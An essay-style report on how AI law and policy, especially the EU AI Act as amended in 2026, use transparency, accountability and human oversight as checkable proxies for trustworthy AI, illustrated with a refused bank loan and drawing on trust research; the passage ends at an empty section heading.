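# Transparency, accountability and human oversight as regulatory proxies for trustworthy AI

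## Trust, trustworthiness and the idea of a regulatory proxy

"Trustworthy AI" is the declared aim of much government law and policy on artificial intelligence, above all the European Union's AI Act, which was adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026. The aim is hard to legislate for because no instrument can measure whether an AI system deserves trust in the way that one can measure the lead in paint. Lawmakers therefore require things that an inspector can check, such as technical documents, notices that AI is in use, explanations of decisions, a human overseer, logs and audits. Whether these requirements make AI systems more trustworthy is a separate question from whether they lead people to trust the systems more, but policymakers have tended to treat the two as one.

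### A refused loan

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to score loan applications. A shopkeeper applies for a loan to refit her shop. The system gives her a low score, a loan officer looks over the file and agrees with the score, and the bank turns her down.

The shopkeeper has a letter of refusal, but she cannot see which of her details counted against her or how people with similar accounts fared, and she may not know that the bank used AI. She is an affected person, meaning someone about whom an AI system helps to make a decision. Affected people often never use the system themselves.

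The loan officer does use the system, so he knows more, though less than one might expect. He sees scores and files every day and learns to notice when a score looks odd, but he only finds out about one kind of mistake. If the system scores a bad borrower too high, the bank finds out when the repayments stop, but if it scores a good borrower too low, nobody finds out, because she never gets the loan she would have repaid. After a year, he could be confident in a system that turns away good customers every week.

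The regulator can demand what neither of them sees, such as test results, a description of the training data and the logs. But its staff still depend heavily on what the bank and the system's developer choose to record, and those records cover past cases, not the next applicant's. The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which prepared the ground for the AI Act, warned that authorities and affected persons "might lack the means to verify" how an AI-assisted decision was made, and so whether anyone had broken the law.

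### Trust, reliance and calibration

All three therefore have to act on a system that they cannot fully check. The most widely used definition of trust, which comes from management research, fits this situation. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that this party will do something that matters to the person trusting, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". They added vulnerability to earlier definitions, meaning that someone who trusts has something to lose and no guarantee of keeping it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill likewise said, in a lecture the University of Cambridge has put online, that "where we have guarantees or proofs, we don't need to trust."

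The definition excludes some things that look like trust. An employee may work well with a colleague he distrusts because he knows a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any trickery. Mayer and colleagues count that as cooperation, since the employee takes hardly any risk. Predictability isn't enough for trust either. A boss who always punishes people for bringing him bad news is predictable, so nobody brings him any. A scoring system that marks down every applicant from one postcode is predictable in the same way.

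Here, trust means a person's willingness to be vulnerable to something whose behaviour they cannot fully check or control. Trustworthiness means the properties of a system, and of those who run it, that make trust in it well placed. Perceived trustworthiness is a person's judgement of how trustworthy the system is, and it is often wrong. In the 1995 model, trust depends on the ability, benevolence and integrity that the trusting person sees in the other party. The bank's real record therefore affects the shopkeeper's trust only through what she believes about the bank.

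Reliance, by contrast, means acting on a system's output, which a person can do without trusting it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with machines such as autopilots, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, with other factors intervening between them. An operator may trust a machine but leave it off because there is no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Conversely, a loan officer with four minutes per file may follow a score that he does not trust. A bank that reports how often its staff accept the system's recommendations has therefore measured their reliance on it but learned little about whether they trust it.

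Lee and See use the word calibration for the match between a person's trust and what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. Through overtrust, pilots failed to step in as their autopilot crashed an Airbus A320, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course until the ship ran aground. Through distrust, operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit. Here, calibrated trust means trust that matches the system's actual trustworthiness. This is slightly broader than Lee and See's usage because it also covers the conduct of the people behind the system.

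Getting the average level of trust right isn't enough. Lee and See add that trust should be specific, attaching to particular functions of a system, and should have good resolution, so that a large change in capability produces a correspondingly large change in trust. If the bank's system predicts repayment well for people on a salary and badly for the self-employed, a loan officer who trusts it moderately for every applicant will trust it too little when a nurse applies and too much when the shopkeeper does.

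Some philosophers would object to all talk of trusting such a system. Mayer and colleagues wrote their definition for a party whom the trusting person perceives as acting with volition, and on most accounts a scoring system has no will. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) sets out the dispute. On what it calls motivational accounts, to trust someone is to rely on their goodwill or their sense of obligation. AI systems have neither, so people can only rely on them, as they rely on a seat belt. Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the expert group behind the EU's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, accordingly called the idea "conceptual nonsense". Epistemic accounts define trust as well-founded expectations about performance. This definition can cover AI, but it makes trust hard to distinguish from reliance. Katherine Hawley's work, as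 presented in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, suggests that the difference is commitment. If you have given me reason to count on you for lunch, I can feel betrayed when you bring none, but if you made no commitment, I have only missed lunch. Zanotti and colleagues want to keep the term "trustworthy AI" for the value-laden side of designing and using these systems, as a notion related to trust between people but distinct from it. The dispute matters less for regulation than it may seem to, because the bank and the developer behind the score do make commitments and can break them. The definition of trustworthiness above includes them for that reason.

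### Why more trust is the wrong target

If trust can be too high as well as too low, a policy that tries to raise it may do harm. In her half of O'Neill and Bardrick's *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (2017), a briefing for the British Academy, O'Neill argues that raising trust in institutions across the board is a foolish goal. She thinks people should trust the institutions that deserve it and withhold trust from the rest. Her example is Bernie Madoff, who defrauded investors of billions over almost two decades. More trust would not have helped them. O'Neill's lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009) gives an example of mistaken mistrust, the parents who refused the MMR vaccine and exposed their own and other people's children to measles.

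O'Neill is also critical of opinion polls about trust. A British poll in 2007 found that 90% of people trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% trusted journalists. Such figures measure attitudes towards a type of person, which may not reflect the evidence, and they don't help anyone decide whether to believe a particular doctor or journalist. For O'Neill, inferring trustworthiness from trust is like arguing that 50,000 buyers of a biscuit cannot be wrong. The same caution applies to any survey in which most people say they trust AI.

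Well-placed trust needs evidence of honesty, competence and reliability. This evidence is hard to get, partly because the untrustworthy have good reason to hide it. People therefore rely on indirect evidence, as when a shopper who knows nothing about computers looks at the specification, the brand and the guarantee. O'Neill treats audit as a special case of this approach, and the requirements in AI law are another.

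### Proxies and the two ways they fail

A regulatory proxy is a feature that a rule can require and check in place of a quality that it cannot observe directly. Speed limits, for example, use speed as a proxy for careful driving, which the police cannot measure. In *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment of Trust*, Ho and Caals (2024) interpret the text of the AI Act that the European Parliament had just approved as a mechanism for "assigning proxies of trustworthiness" based on risk. What a developer must show depends on the harm that the system could do to health, safety or fundamental rights. A high-risk system that meets the requirements carries the CE mark, which serves as a mental shortcut for people who will never inspect the system. Ho and Caals expect the standard proxies to be inadequate for systems still on trial, whether in real-world tests or in a "regulatory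 sandbox", a test space that an authority supervises.

A proxy can fail because the feature is present but the quality it stands for is not. O'Neill's example is the consent form in medicine. The form is meant to show that a patient has understood and agreed to a treatment, but it is often so complex that the patient signs without understanding it. The signature protects the hospital from liability but is weak evidence of consent. The bank could likewise hold a complete and accurate technical file on a system that treats the self-employed unfairly.

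The other failure is worse, because the effort to produce the feature damages the quality it stands for. Schools that must hit exam targets teach to the exam, and O'Neill cites Warwick Mansell's book *Education by Numbers* on how far this has distorted the education that the exams were meant to measure. She says that with tick-box methods, staff end up "watching the boxes and not the patient". Ho and Caals cite a related worry about transparency from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, that experts who must justify themselves to laypeople may start to lie, oversimplify or restrict themselves to actions that laypeople can follow. A loan officer who has to write a justification every time he overrules the score might overrule it less often.

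The right remedy depends on which failure a regulator faces. Closer inspection may help if the technical file has little substance, but it will probably make things worse if staff are neglecting applicants to keep the file in order.

### From requirement to uptake

Policymakers use regulatory proxies to stand in for trustworthiness, but also expect these proxies to increase the use of AI. They reason that when a rule sets a requirement, companies comply and their systems become more trustworthy, and that people then notice this, trust the systems and start using them. In its 2020 White Paper on AI, the European Commission called lack of trust "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI", without citing a study, and argued that a clear regulatory framework would build trust among consumers and businesses "and therefore speed up the uptake of the technology". Elsewhere in the White Paper,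 the Commission makes trustworthiness, not trust, the prerequisite for uptake. This switch skips the step in which people have to notice that a system is trustworthy.

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, who also accuse the Commission of conflating trustworthiness with acceptable risk in its 2021 draft, grant that the strategy has something going for it. Nobody can create trust on command, so signalling trustworthiness is the most promising option that regulators have. But every link can break, and in the shopkeeper's case it is easy to see how:

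- Companies may not comply, or may comply in the cheapest way available, and the authorities may miss it. The Commission itself worried that they might lack the technical capability to inspect systems.
- Compliance may not make the system more trustworthy, for either of the reasons just given.
- A real improvement may go unnoticed. The shopkeeper will never read the technical file. If banks have turned down people like her for generations, she may also discount a seal of approval that reassures others, and Laux and colleagues accept that such distrust can be reasonable.
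- Two applicants with the same opinion of the bank may still differ in how far they trust it, because some people are readier to trust than others.
- Trust and uptake may have little to do with each other. The bank may buy the system because it is cheap, and the shopkeeper has no say in the matter. Laux and colleagues make this point about public services, where citizens often cannot opt out.

A reassuring label can also raise perceived trustworthiness without any change to the system. Uptake would then rise, and the policy would have worked by the Commission's measure, even though it had produced overtrust. Whether trust is warranted cannot be judged from uptake figures alone. Each requirement therefore needs to be tested at every link in the chain, as is done in the sections on documentation, notices, oversight, accountability and certification.

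Experience outside AI gives some reason to doubt the whole chain. In her 2009 lecture, O'Neill observed that Britain and other countries had spent twenty or thirty years tightening accountability to improve trustworthiness and thereby trust, yet polls had generally shown trust falling. By 2017 she read the polls differently and thought trust had changed little. Neither reading shows the rise that the chain predicts, though polls can't show how much trust there would have been without the tighter accountability.

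## How the main frameworks define trustworthy AI

Lawmakers need a definition of trustworthy AI before they can choose proxies for it. The European Union first gave this task to the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent panel that the European Commission set up in June 2018. Within about two years, the group developed four ethical principles into a checklist for companies, and lawmakers later made part of this material binding in the AI Act. Standards bodies, international organisations and other governments have also written definitions. These share most of their vocabulary, but transparency, for example, can be a duty of developers under one framework, of governments under another and of nobody under a third.

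### From ethical principles to ALTAI

The group presented its guidelines in April 2019, after a consultation that drew more than 500 comments. The European Commission's summary page, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical, and robust both technically and in its social setting. The group wrote guidance on ethics and robustness and left lawfulness to existing law.

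The ethical part rests on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Explicability means roughly that people can find out what a system is for and, as far as possible, how it reaches its results. No inspector could check a bank for respect for human autonomy, so the group derived seven requirements that come closer to things one can check:

- **Human agency and oversight:** people can make informed decisions, and somebody supervises the system.
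- **Technical robustness and safety:** the system is secure, accurate and reproducible, with a fallback plan for when it fails.
- **Privacy and data governance:** its operators protect personal data and look after the quality of the data.
- **Transparency:** they can trace what the system did, explain it to the people concerned, tell people that they are dealing with AI and be open about its limits.
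- **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness:** they avoid unfair bias and make the system accessible.
- **Societal and environmental well-being:** the system is sustainable, and its operators consider its effects on society.
- **Accountability:** auditors can examine the system, and people whom it harms can obtain redress.

Some items on this list, such as accuracy, are properties of the bank's scoring system, while others, such as redress, depend on the bank. Including both makes sense if trustworthiness includes the conduct of the people in charge. But the list also stretches the meaning of "trustworthy" by including energy use, which doesn't help the loan officer judge whether the scores are right. A system could waste a lot of electricity and still deserve his trust on every file. The word has come close to meaning "good in all the ways the group cared about", so it is hard to find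 a single measurement that would show a system to be trustworthy.

The guidelines included a draft checklist, which companies and other organisations tested in the second half of 2019. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), and the High-Level Expert Group on AI also drew on fifty in-depth interviews. The group's final version, *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), is a self-assessment. An organisation using it should first examine the system's effects on fundamental rights, then assemble a team of designers, data scientists, lawyers, managers and front-line staff to work through questions under each of the seven headings.

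The questions on human oversight show how concrete the group made this principle. The team records whether a human is "in the loop", "on the loop" or "in command". A human in the loop can intervene in every decision cycle. A human on the loop can intervene during design and monitors the system in operation. A human in command oversees the system's activity as a whole and decides when to use it, if at all. For example, a loan officer who must approve each score is in the loop, while the head of lending, who can withdraw the system, is in command. The team then answers whether these people have been trained and whether there is a stop button or another way to abort an operation safely.

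Other questions are much less demanding. One is whether the organisation "considered" establishing an AI ethics review board, so a company that considered one and decided against it can truthfully answer yes. Organisations may also pick the parts of the list they find relevant. The group does not guarantee that a system assessed with ALTAI meets the seven requirements.

The part on explanations also has a gap. The group's introduction to the questions says that people affected by decisions should have them explained and understand them, so that they can contest them. But the two questions that follow cover only whether you explained the decisions to users and whether you continuously survey users on their understanding. Elsewhere in the list, the group distinguishes users from "subjects", its term for affected people. The bank could therefore answer both questions well by explaining its decisions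 to its loan officers and surveying them every month, without explaining to the shopkeeper why it refused her.

### What the AI Act made binding

The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha observes that most regulators issued ethics guidelines and recommendations, while the EU opted for binding rules. Article 1 of the AI Act lists promoting "human-centric and trustworthy" AI among the law's purposes, alongside ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, but the Act's list of definitions in Article 3 does not include "trustworthy".

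The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, come closest to a definition. Under Recital 7, which Springlex (2024) reproduces, the common rules for high-risk systems are to take the 2019 guidelines into account. *Recital 27*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the group's seven requirements again but calls them "non-binding ethical principles". It explains six of them in about a sentence each but does not explain accountability.

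The binding part is narrower. For high-risk systems, a category that includes credit scoring, Article 8 obliges providers to meet the requirements in the seven articles that follow:

| Article | Subject | Nearest requirement in the 2019 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Robustness and safety; accountability |
| 10 | Data and data governance, including checks for bias | Data governance; fairness |
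| 11 | Technical documentation | Transparency; accountability |
| 12 | Automatic logs | Transparency; accountability |
| 13 | Information for deployers | Transparency |
| 14 | Human oversight | Human agency and oversight |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Robustness and safety |

The seven articles address fairness mainly as a matter of biased data. Accountability has no article of its own, although the documents, logs, conformity assessments and fines all support it. Societal and environmental well-being is missing from the seven articles, and Article 95 leaves it mostly to voluntary codes of conduct. Companies can also use these codes to apply the high-risk requirements, or elements of the 2019 guidelines, to systems outside the high-risk category. For an online shop that uses AI to recommend shoes, the checklist is therefore still voluntary, roughly as it was for everyone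 in 2020.

The expert group's guidelines treated lawfulness as one of three parts of trustworthiness, so a system could obey every law and still not be trustworthy. The European Commission's public page on the later law, *AI Act*, says the Act ensures that "Europeans can trust what AI has to offer". This makes legal compliance sufficient for trustworthiness, or at least presents it that way to the public.

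### The timetable after the 2026 amendment

Most of Articles 8 to 15 would have applied to systems like the bank's from August 2026. They don't yet, because the EU postponed them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were running late. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council took its decision on 29 June. The presidents of both institutions signed the regulation on 8 July, and it came into force on 27 July. (European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, gives 29 May as the date of adoption, which doesn't match the regulation's own record.)

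| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the original eight prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models; governance; most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | The general date of application, which includes Article 50 on notices and labels |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI-generated intimate images without consent and child sexual abuse material; marking of synthetic content by systems already on the market before 2 August |
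| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in the regulated products in Annex I, such as medical devices |

In December 2026, the articles that set out most of what the Act means by trustworthy AI do not yet apply to any high-risk system. People already have the right to know when they are talking to a chatbot, but the rules for the system that scored the shopkeeper will not apply for another year.

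She may wait longer than that. Under the amended Article 111, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt unless its design changes significantly. The exemption covers the type and model, so a developer that has lawfully sold one copy before the deadline may keep selling identical copies without additional certification. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but systems used by private banks have no such deadline. In 2029, two banks could therefore use similar scoring systems with only one subject to Articles 8 to 15. Developers often update software, so much will depend on what the authorities count as a significant change.

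The amendment also softened Article 4, on AI literacy, the knowledge people need to use AI sensibly. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of it. Now they must take measures to support its development, but need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. This matters because the value of an explanation or an oversight role depends on the person given it. A loan officer who doesn't understand what a score can and can't predict, for example, will struggle to judge how far to trust it.

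### Definitions beyond the AI Act

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its non-binding *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* in May 2019, a few weeks after the European guidelines. Its five principles for trustworthy AI cover inclusive growth and well-being; the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. A revision in May 2024 added, among other things, that people should be able to override, repair or safely decommission a system that threatens to cause undue harm. In the preamble, OECD governments describe trustworthiness as a key factor in the adoption of AI, a link the Commission also drew in its 2020 White Paper.

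The OECD and the EU define trustworthiness by listing desirable qualities. *ISO/IEC TS 5723* (2022), a vocabulary from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, gives a general definition of it as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". It lists accountability, transparency, safety, controllability and other qualities as characteristics that may matter in a given context.

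This definition is compact, but it has two odd consequences. First, it makes trustworthiness relative to what people expect. If banks have refused to lend in a neighbourhood for generations, residents may expect nothing from them, and a poor scoring system could meet those expectations perfectly. Second, requiring verifiability makes the proxy part of the concept. A scoring system that treats everyone fairly would not count as trustworthy if nobody could demonstrate its fairness. That may suit an engineer writing a contract, since an expectation that nobody can check is useless to her. It is less convincing as an account of what deserves trust, because trust matters most when people cannot check.

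The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* for voluntary use in January 2023. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the others and holds that a system is only as trustworthy as its weakest characteristic, so good documentation can't make up for bad predictions. NIST also acknowledges, more plainly than most official documents do, that a transparent system may still be inaccurate, insecure or unfair.

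American federal policy has since changed. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's October 2023 executive order on "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" AI. NIST's framework did not depend on that order and remained in place after its revocation, but the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended removing the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Federal policy still refers to trust, but two memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget, which sets rules for federal agencies, associate public trust with quite different properties. The first, issued in April 2025 on "Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust", gave agencies a year to put safeguards such as testing, human oversight and appeals in place for high-impact uses. The second, issued in December 2025, aimed to increase public trust through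 "unbiased AI principles", which require language models that agencies buy to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and gave agencies until March 2026 to adapt their purchasing policies.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with a wider membership than the EU, opened its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law* for signature in September 2024. The treaty binds only the parties that ratify it, and takes effect once five have done so, including at least three Council of Europe members. It covers public authorities and companies acting for them, while each party chooses how to address the risks from other private firms. The treaty does not define trustworthiness, but Article 12 requires governments to take measures, as appropriate, to promote the reliability of AI systems "and trust in their outputs". Pairing trust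 with reliability helps, but the article does not prevent a government from promoting trust faster than reliability.

South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust does not define trust, despite its title. The National Assembly passed it in December 2024, and it has applied since 22 January 2026. The Act combines support for the AI industry with duties for companies that offer generative AI or "high-impact" AI, such as systems for screening loans. Companies must tell users in advance that a product relies on either kind. For high-impact systems, they must also manage risks, plan how to explain results, arrange human supervision and keep records. Fines go up to 30 million won, or roughly 20,000 dollars, but the government has promised not to impose them for at least the first year.

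| Framework | Legal force | What makes AI trustworthy | Transparency | Accountability | Human oversight | Whose trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines and ALTAI (High-Level Expert Group on AI) | Voluntary | Lawful, ethical, robust; seven requirements | Traceability, explanations, notice of AI and its limits | Audit, risk management, redress | Human in the loop, on the loop or in command | Users, affected people, society |
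| EU AI Act | Binding, in stages to 2028 | No definition; duties depend on risk | Information for deployers; notices and labels for the public | No single article; documents, assessments, fines | Providers design for it; deployers assign people | The European public, as potential adopters |
| OECD principles | Non-binding | Five principles | Information to understand and challenge outputs | Answering for a system's proper functioning, according to role | Safeguards, including means to override | The public and adopters |
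| NIST framework | Voluntary | Seven characteristics | Information about the system for those who interact with it | Paired with transparency | Organisations define roles and processes | Users, affected communities, organisations |
| ISO/IEC TS 5723 | Voluntary vocabulary | Meeting stakeholders' expectations verifiably | A characteristic, not a duty | A characteristic, not a duty | "Controllability" only | Stakeholders in general |
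| Council of Europe convention | Binding on parties that ratify | No definition | Governments ensure "adequate" requirements | Governments ensure responsibility for harm to rights | Oversight, which can be institutional | People exposed to AI outputs |
| South Korean act | Binding since January 2026 | No definition | Advance notice to users; labels on generated content | Risk plans, records, small fines | Human supervision of high-impact AI | Users and the public |

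### One word, different duties

Entries in the same column of the table differ more than they appear to. If the shopkeeper hears that the bank's system is "transparent", under Article 13 of the AI Act this would mean that the developer gave the bank proper instructions. She would receive nothing under that article, though other articles do cover her, as later sections describe. Under Article 50, it would mean that people know when they are talking to a machine or looking at synthetic content, which doesn't help with a credit score. She would probably want the OECD's version, because it includes information that lets people challenge an output that harms them, but the OECD can't make the bank provide it. South Korea's advance notice goes to users, whom the law defines separately from affected persons. A company can therefore be fully transparent to the bank that buys its system without being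 transparent to the bank's customers.

Definitions of oversight vary even more. In ALTAI and Article 14 of the AI Act, it concerns a person who can watch a system in use and intervene. The Council of Europe's treaty uses the word without "human" in front of it, and under the official explanatory report it can include audits, certification programmes and supervisory authorities. A country could have an excellent regulator but no loan officer with the power to overrule a score, or the reverse. The officer may notice that one file looks wrong, while the regulator is better placed to notice that the system rejects self-employed applicants too often.

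In its glossary, the High-Level Expert Group on AI accepts that accountability may express an ethical standard with no legal consequences. It gives the example of technology firms that decline to invest in facial recognition although no law forbids it. Nobody can call such a firm to account if it later decides to invest. Accountability in the stricter sense requires a body that can judge the firm's conduct and impose consequences. The AI Act and the Korean law provide for such consequences in the form of fines, whereas the voluntary frameworks depend on organisations to hold themselves to account or on someone else, such as a court or a large customer, to do so.

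### Whether anyone has to measure trust

None of these frameworks requires a provider or deployer to show how far people trust a system, let alone whether that trust matches what the system deserves. ALTAI comes closest, with a continuous survey to find out whether users understand the system's decisions and a question about whether the organisation has procedures to stop users from relying on it too much. But users can understand a system without trusting it. A loan officer, for example, may distrust a score because they understand exactly how it works. A procedure against over-reliance also doesn't show how much users over-rely on the system.

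In the same document, the expert group nonetheless calls explainability "crucial for building and maintaining users' trust" and expects traceability to build trust in AI across society. It cites no evidence for either claim and gives organisations no question that would test it. NIST encourages organisations to collect feedback from users and affected communities, and the American memorandum of April 2025 has agencies consult the public about high-impact uses. Both could reveal complaints, but people who complain are seldom a fair sample of those affected, and the shopkeeper can't complain about a system she doesn't know exists.

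Even *ISO/IEC TS 5723*, which defines trustworthiness by stakeholders' expectations, gives no method for finding out what they expect. European legislators could have filled this gap for the law as a whole through Article 112 of the AI Act, which requires the Commission to review the Act regularly. The topics they listed for review include enforcement, standards and voluntary codes of conduct, but not whether people's trust in AI has become better placed.

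## How people decide whether to trust an AI system

People can respond to an improvement in an AI system only if some sign of it reaches them and they read it correctly. Psychologists have described a similar problem in how people judge each other. People can't directly see whether a new colleague is an extravert, so they judge by how much she talks and how brightly she dresses, and they are sometimes wrong. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (2025), by Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, applies this idea to AI in its trustworthiness assessment model. The paper draws on earlier experiments but reports no new ones, so the model is a theory that still needs testing.

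### From the system to an impression of it

In the model, a system's actual trustworthiness is hidden but gives rise to cues. Almost anything can be a cue, including the accuracy figure in the manual, a strange output, a slow response, a company logo or a colleague's opinion. The person notices some of these, weighs each one and forms a perception of how trustworthy the system is. The accuracy of that perception depends on the relevance and availability of the cues, and on how the person detects and uses them.

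A cue is relevant to the extent that it varies with the quality being judged. The share of past borrowers who repaid at each score is highly relevant to whether a bank's credit scores are accurate, while the fame of the developer's brand is less relevant. A friendly, human-sounding voice can raise trust even though it may be entirely irrelevant, since a developer can add one to a bad system as easily as to a good one. Cues also lose relevance over time. Repayment figures from before a recession are a poor guide to lending during it, and Schlicker and colleagues suggest putting an expiry date on some cues.

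Even a highly relevant cue is useless if it isn't available. The loan officer would judge the system better if he knew that its training data contained few self-employed people, but the developer may never have told the bank.

The person then has to detect the cue. A warning behind a faint hyperlink is available, but an officer with four minutes per file won't find it. Finally, the person has to use the cue accurately, by interpreting it correctly and weighting it according to its relevance. People often fail at this. Laypeople's impressions depend more on a few experiences of their own than on large-scale test results, and early errors count for more than later ones. Two officers could disagree about the same system for months because one of them saw its mistakes in the first week.

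An inaccurate impression isn't always the person's fault. The loan officer, who never hears about the good borrowers his bank turned away, may weigh everything he sees sensibly and still overrate the system. Schlicker and colleagues call such an assessment justified but inaccurate, and warn against accusing people of poorly calibrated trust when they never received the relevant cue. More training would not give this officer the cue he needs, but the bank could produce it by lending to a small random sample of applicants with low scores and seeing who repays.

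Schlicker and colleagues define actual trustworthiness relative to each person's own standards, which is harder to accept than the rest of their model. A novice may find a diagnostic system with 85% accuracy good enough because she would do worse alone, while an expert may want 95%. If a system recognises skin cancer with 95% accuracy on light skin and 80% on dark skin, a light-skinned patient and a dark-skinned patient who both require 90% should reach different verdicts. These judgements are sensible, but the definition also implies, as Schlicker and colleagues accept, that people can make a system more trustworthy by expecting less of it. ISO's definition has the same flaw. The skin cancer example doesn't depend on defining trustworthiness this way, because the patients have the same standard and the system works better for one than the other. Trustworthiness can vary with the task and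 the person affected without varying with how little that person has learned to expect.

Schlicker and colleagues picture a person's impression of a system as a circle that starts out full of uncertainty. Favourable evidence fills part of the circle, unfavourable evidence fills another part, and the rest stays uncertain. The person trusts the system once the favourable part passes a threshold, which is lower for people who trust readily. Whether they act on that trust depends on a second threshold, which rises with the risks and falls with the benefits. After reading the same reassuring report, one loan officer might therefore trust the system while another does not, or both might rely on it only for small loans.

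### Cues that other people pass on

Much of what people know about an AI system comes from someone else. The developer tests it and writes a summary, a certification body may issue a certificate based on that summary, the bank's managers see the certificate and recommend the system to staff, and the loan officer tells an applicant that it is reliable. Schlicker and colleagues call this kind of second-hand information secondary cues. They save a lot of effort, since few people have the time or skill to test a system, but each one reflects the standards of the person who produced it. The managers may call the system trustworthy because it reduces losses, while the applicant wants to know whether it treats her fairly.

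Information about a system also gets lost before it reaches the people deciding whether to trust it. The developer of a lending system might report its accuracy but leave out how many good and bad borrowers it correctly identifies. If 95 of every 100 borrowers repay, a system that approves everyone is 95% accurate but identifies none of the borrowers who default. Companies sometimes deliberately omit or falsify information, as Volkswagen did with its emissions data. Even an honest cue can mislead people who see a "trustworthy AI" label, because they may assume that it covers their own standards and not check further.

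### Careful reading and rules of thumb

In *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, Liao and Sundar (2022) draw on older research about attitudes and websites to distinguish two ways people use a cue once they have noticed it. They may examine the information carefully and reason about it, or the cue may trigger a rule of thumb, such as that official bodies know what they are doing, that machines are more reliable than people, or that numbers are a sign of intelligence. Another such rule is that a system that can explain itself must be good at its job, which people can apply without reading the explanation.

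People tend to use rules of thumb when they lack the ability or motivation to reason carefully. A loan officer could probably understand a page of test results but has a queue of files to get through. A shopkeeper may have every reason to study the system but no training in statistics. Publishing more detail won't make either of them reason more carefully, and it may give them more cues for their rules of thumb. In a survey of 2,500 web users that Liao and Sundar cite, the cue people mentioned most often when judging a website was its visual design.

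Rules of thumb aren't necessarily bad. Liao and Sundar give the example of people who think better of a system when its output matches their own opinion, which may be a reasonable test for an expert but is a poor one for a novice. They call a cue warranted if the developer uses it truthfully, it reflects the system's real qualities, and it leads the intended users to well-calibrated trust. To encourage truthfulness, they recommend cues that are expensive to produce, such as audits and thorough documentation, because a developer with a bad system would struggle to fake them. They concede that this favours large companies.

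Much of what the AI Act requires is expensive in this sense, which helps with the first condition, and most of it is relevant, which meets the second. The third condition is harder to meet because the people who have to decide whether to trust a high-risk system don't see its technical file, and the CE mark gives them nothing to reason about. A regulator can check the first two conditions by inspecting the developer, but would have to study users to check the third.

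### What users say they look for

In *Bridging the Knowledge Gap*, Benk, Wettstein and colleagues (2025) asked users of large language models how they would tell whether a system meets the usual standards for trustworthy AI. They drew 68 criteria from twelve interviews and sorted them under 13 broad standards. They then surveyed 379 people through the recruitment platform Prolific. (The introduction gives 348, but the abstract and methods section give 379.) Participants rated each standard from 1 to 100 and chose between pairs of criteria.

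Privacy came first with an average of 87, just ahead of safety and security. Accountability, fairness and performance followed at 76 to 77, and sustainability was last at 61. Participants had a narrow idea of transparency. About four in five chose information on how the provider handles data over information about the outputs, the developer or the system itself. Data protection law covers data handling more than the AI Act's transparency articles do, so the users' priority has little overlap with what the Act means by transparency.

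These ratings partly reflect what people already know about. The interviewees talked easily about privacy but had trouble with audits, and one asked who controlled the whole thing and by what criteria. Another said she would have put explainability and privacy first before the discussion, but chose accountability after it. A regulator who relied only on users' initial preferences would neglect safeguards that nobody had explained to them.

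Benk and colleagues also borrow a distinction from economics. Users can check some qualities of an AI system before they use it, for instance by reading the provider's privacy policy, and others by using it. They cannot judge a third group even afterwards, such as whether a chatbot gives them a balanced range of views. Fairness in lending belongs in this third group, because the shopkeeper sees one decision and would need to see thousands to judge whether the lender is fair. Proxies matter most for these qualities, and users are least able to correct a bad proxy for them from their own experience.

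The survey shows that people say privacy is important, but it does not show that they use evidence about privacy to decide whether to trust something. Several interviewees felt they had no such decision to make, including one who said, "Ultimately, I am at the mercy of others and have to trust".

### What predicts trust

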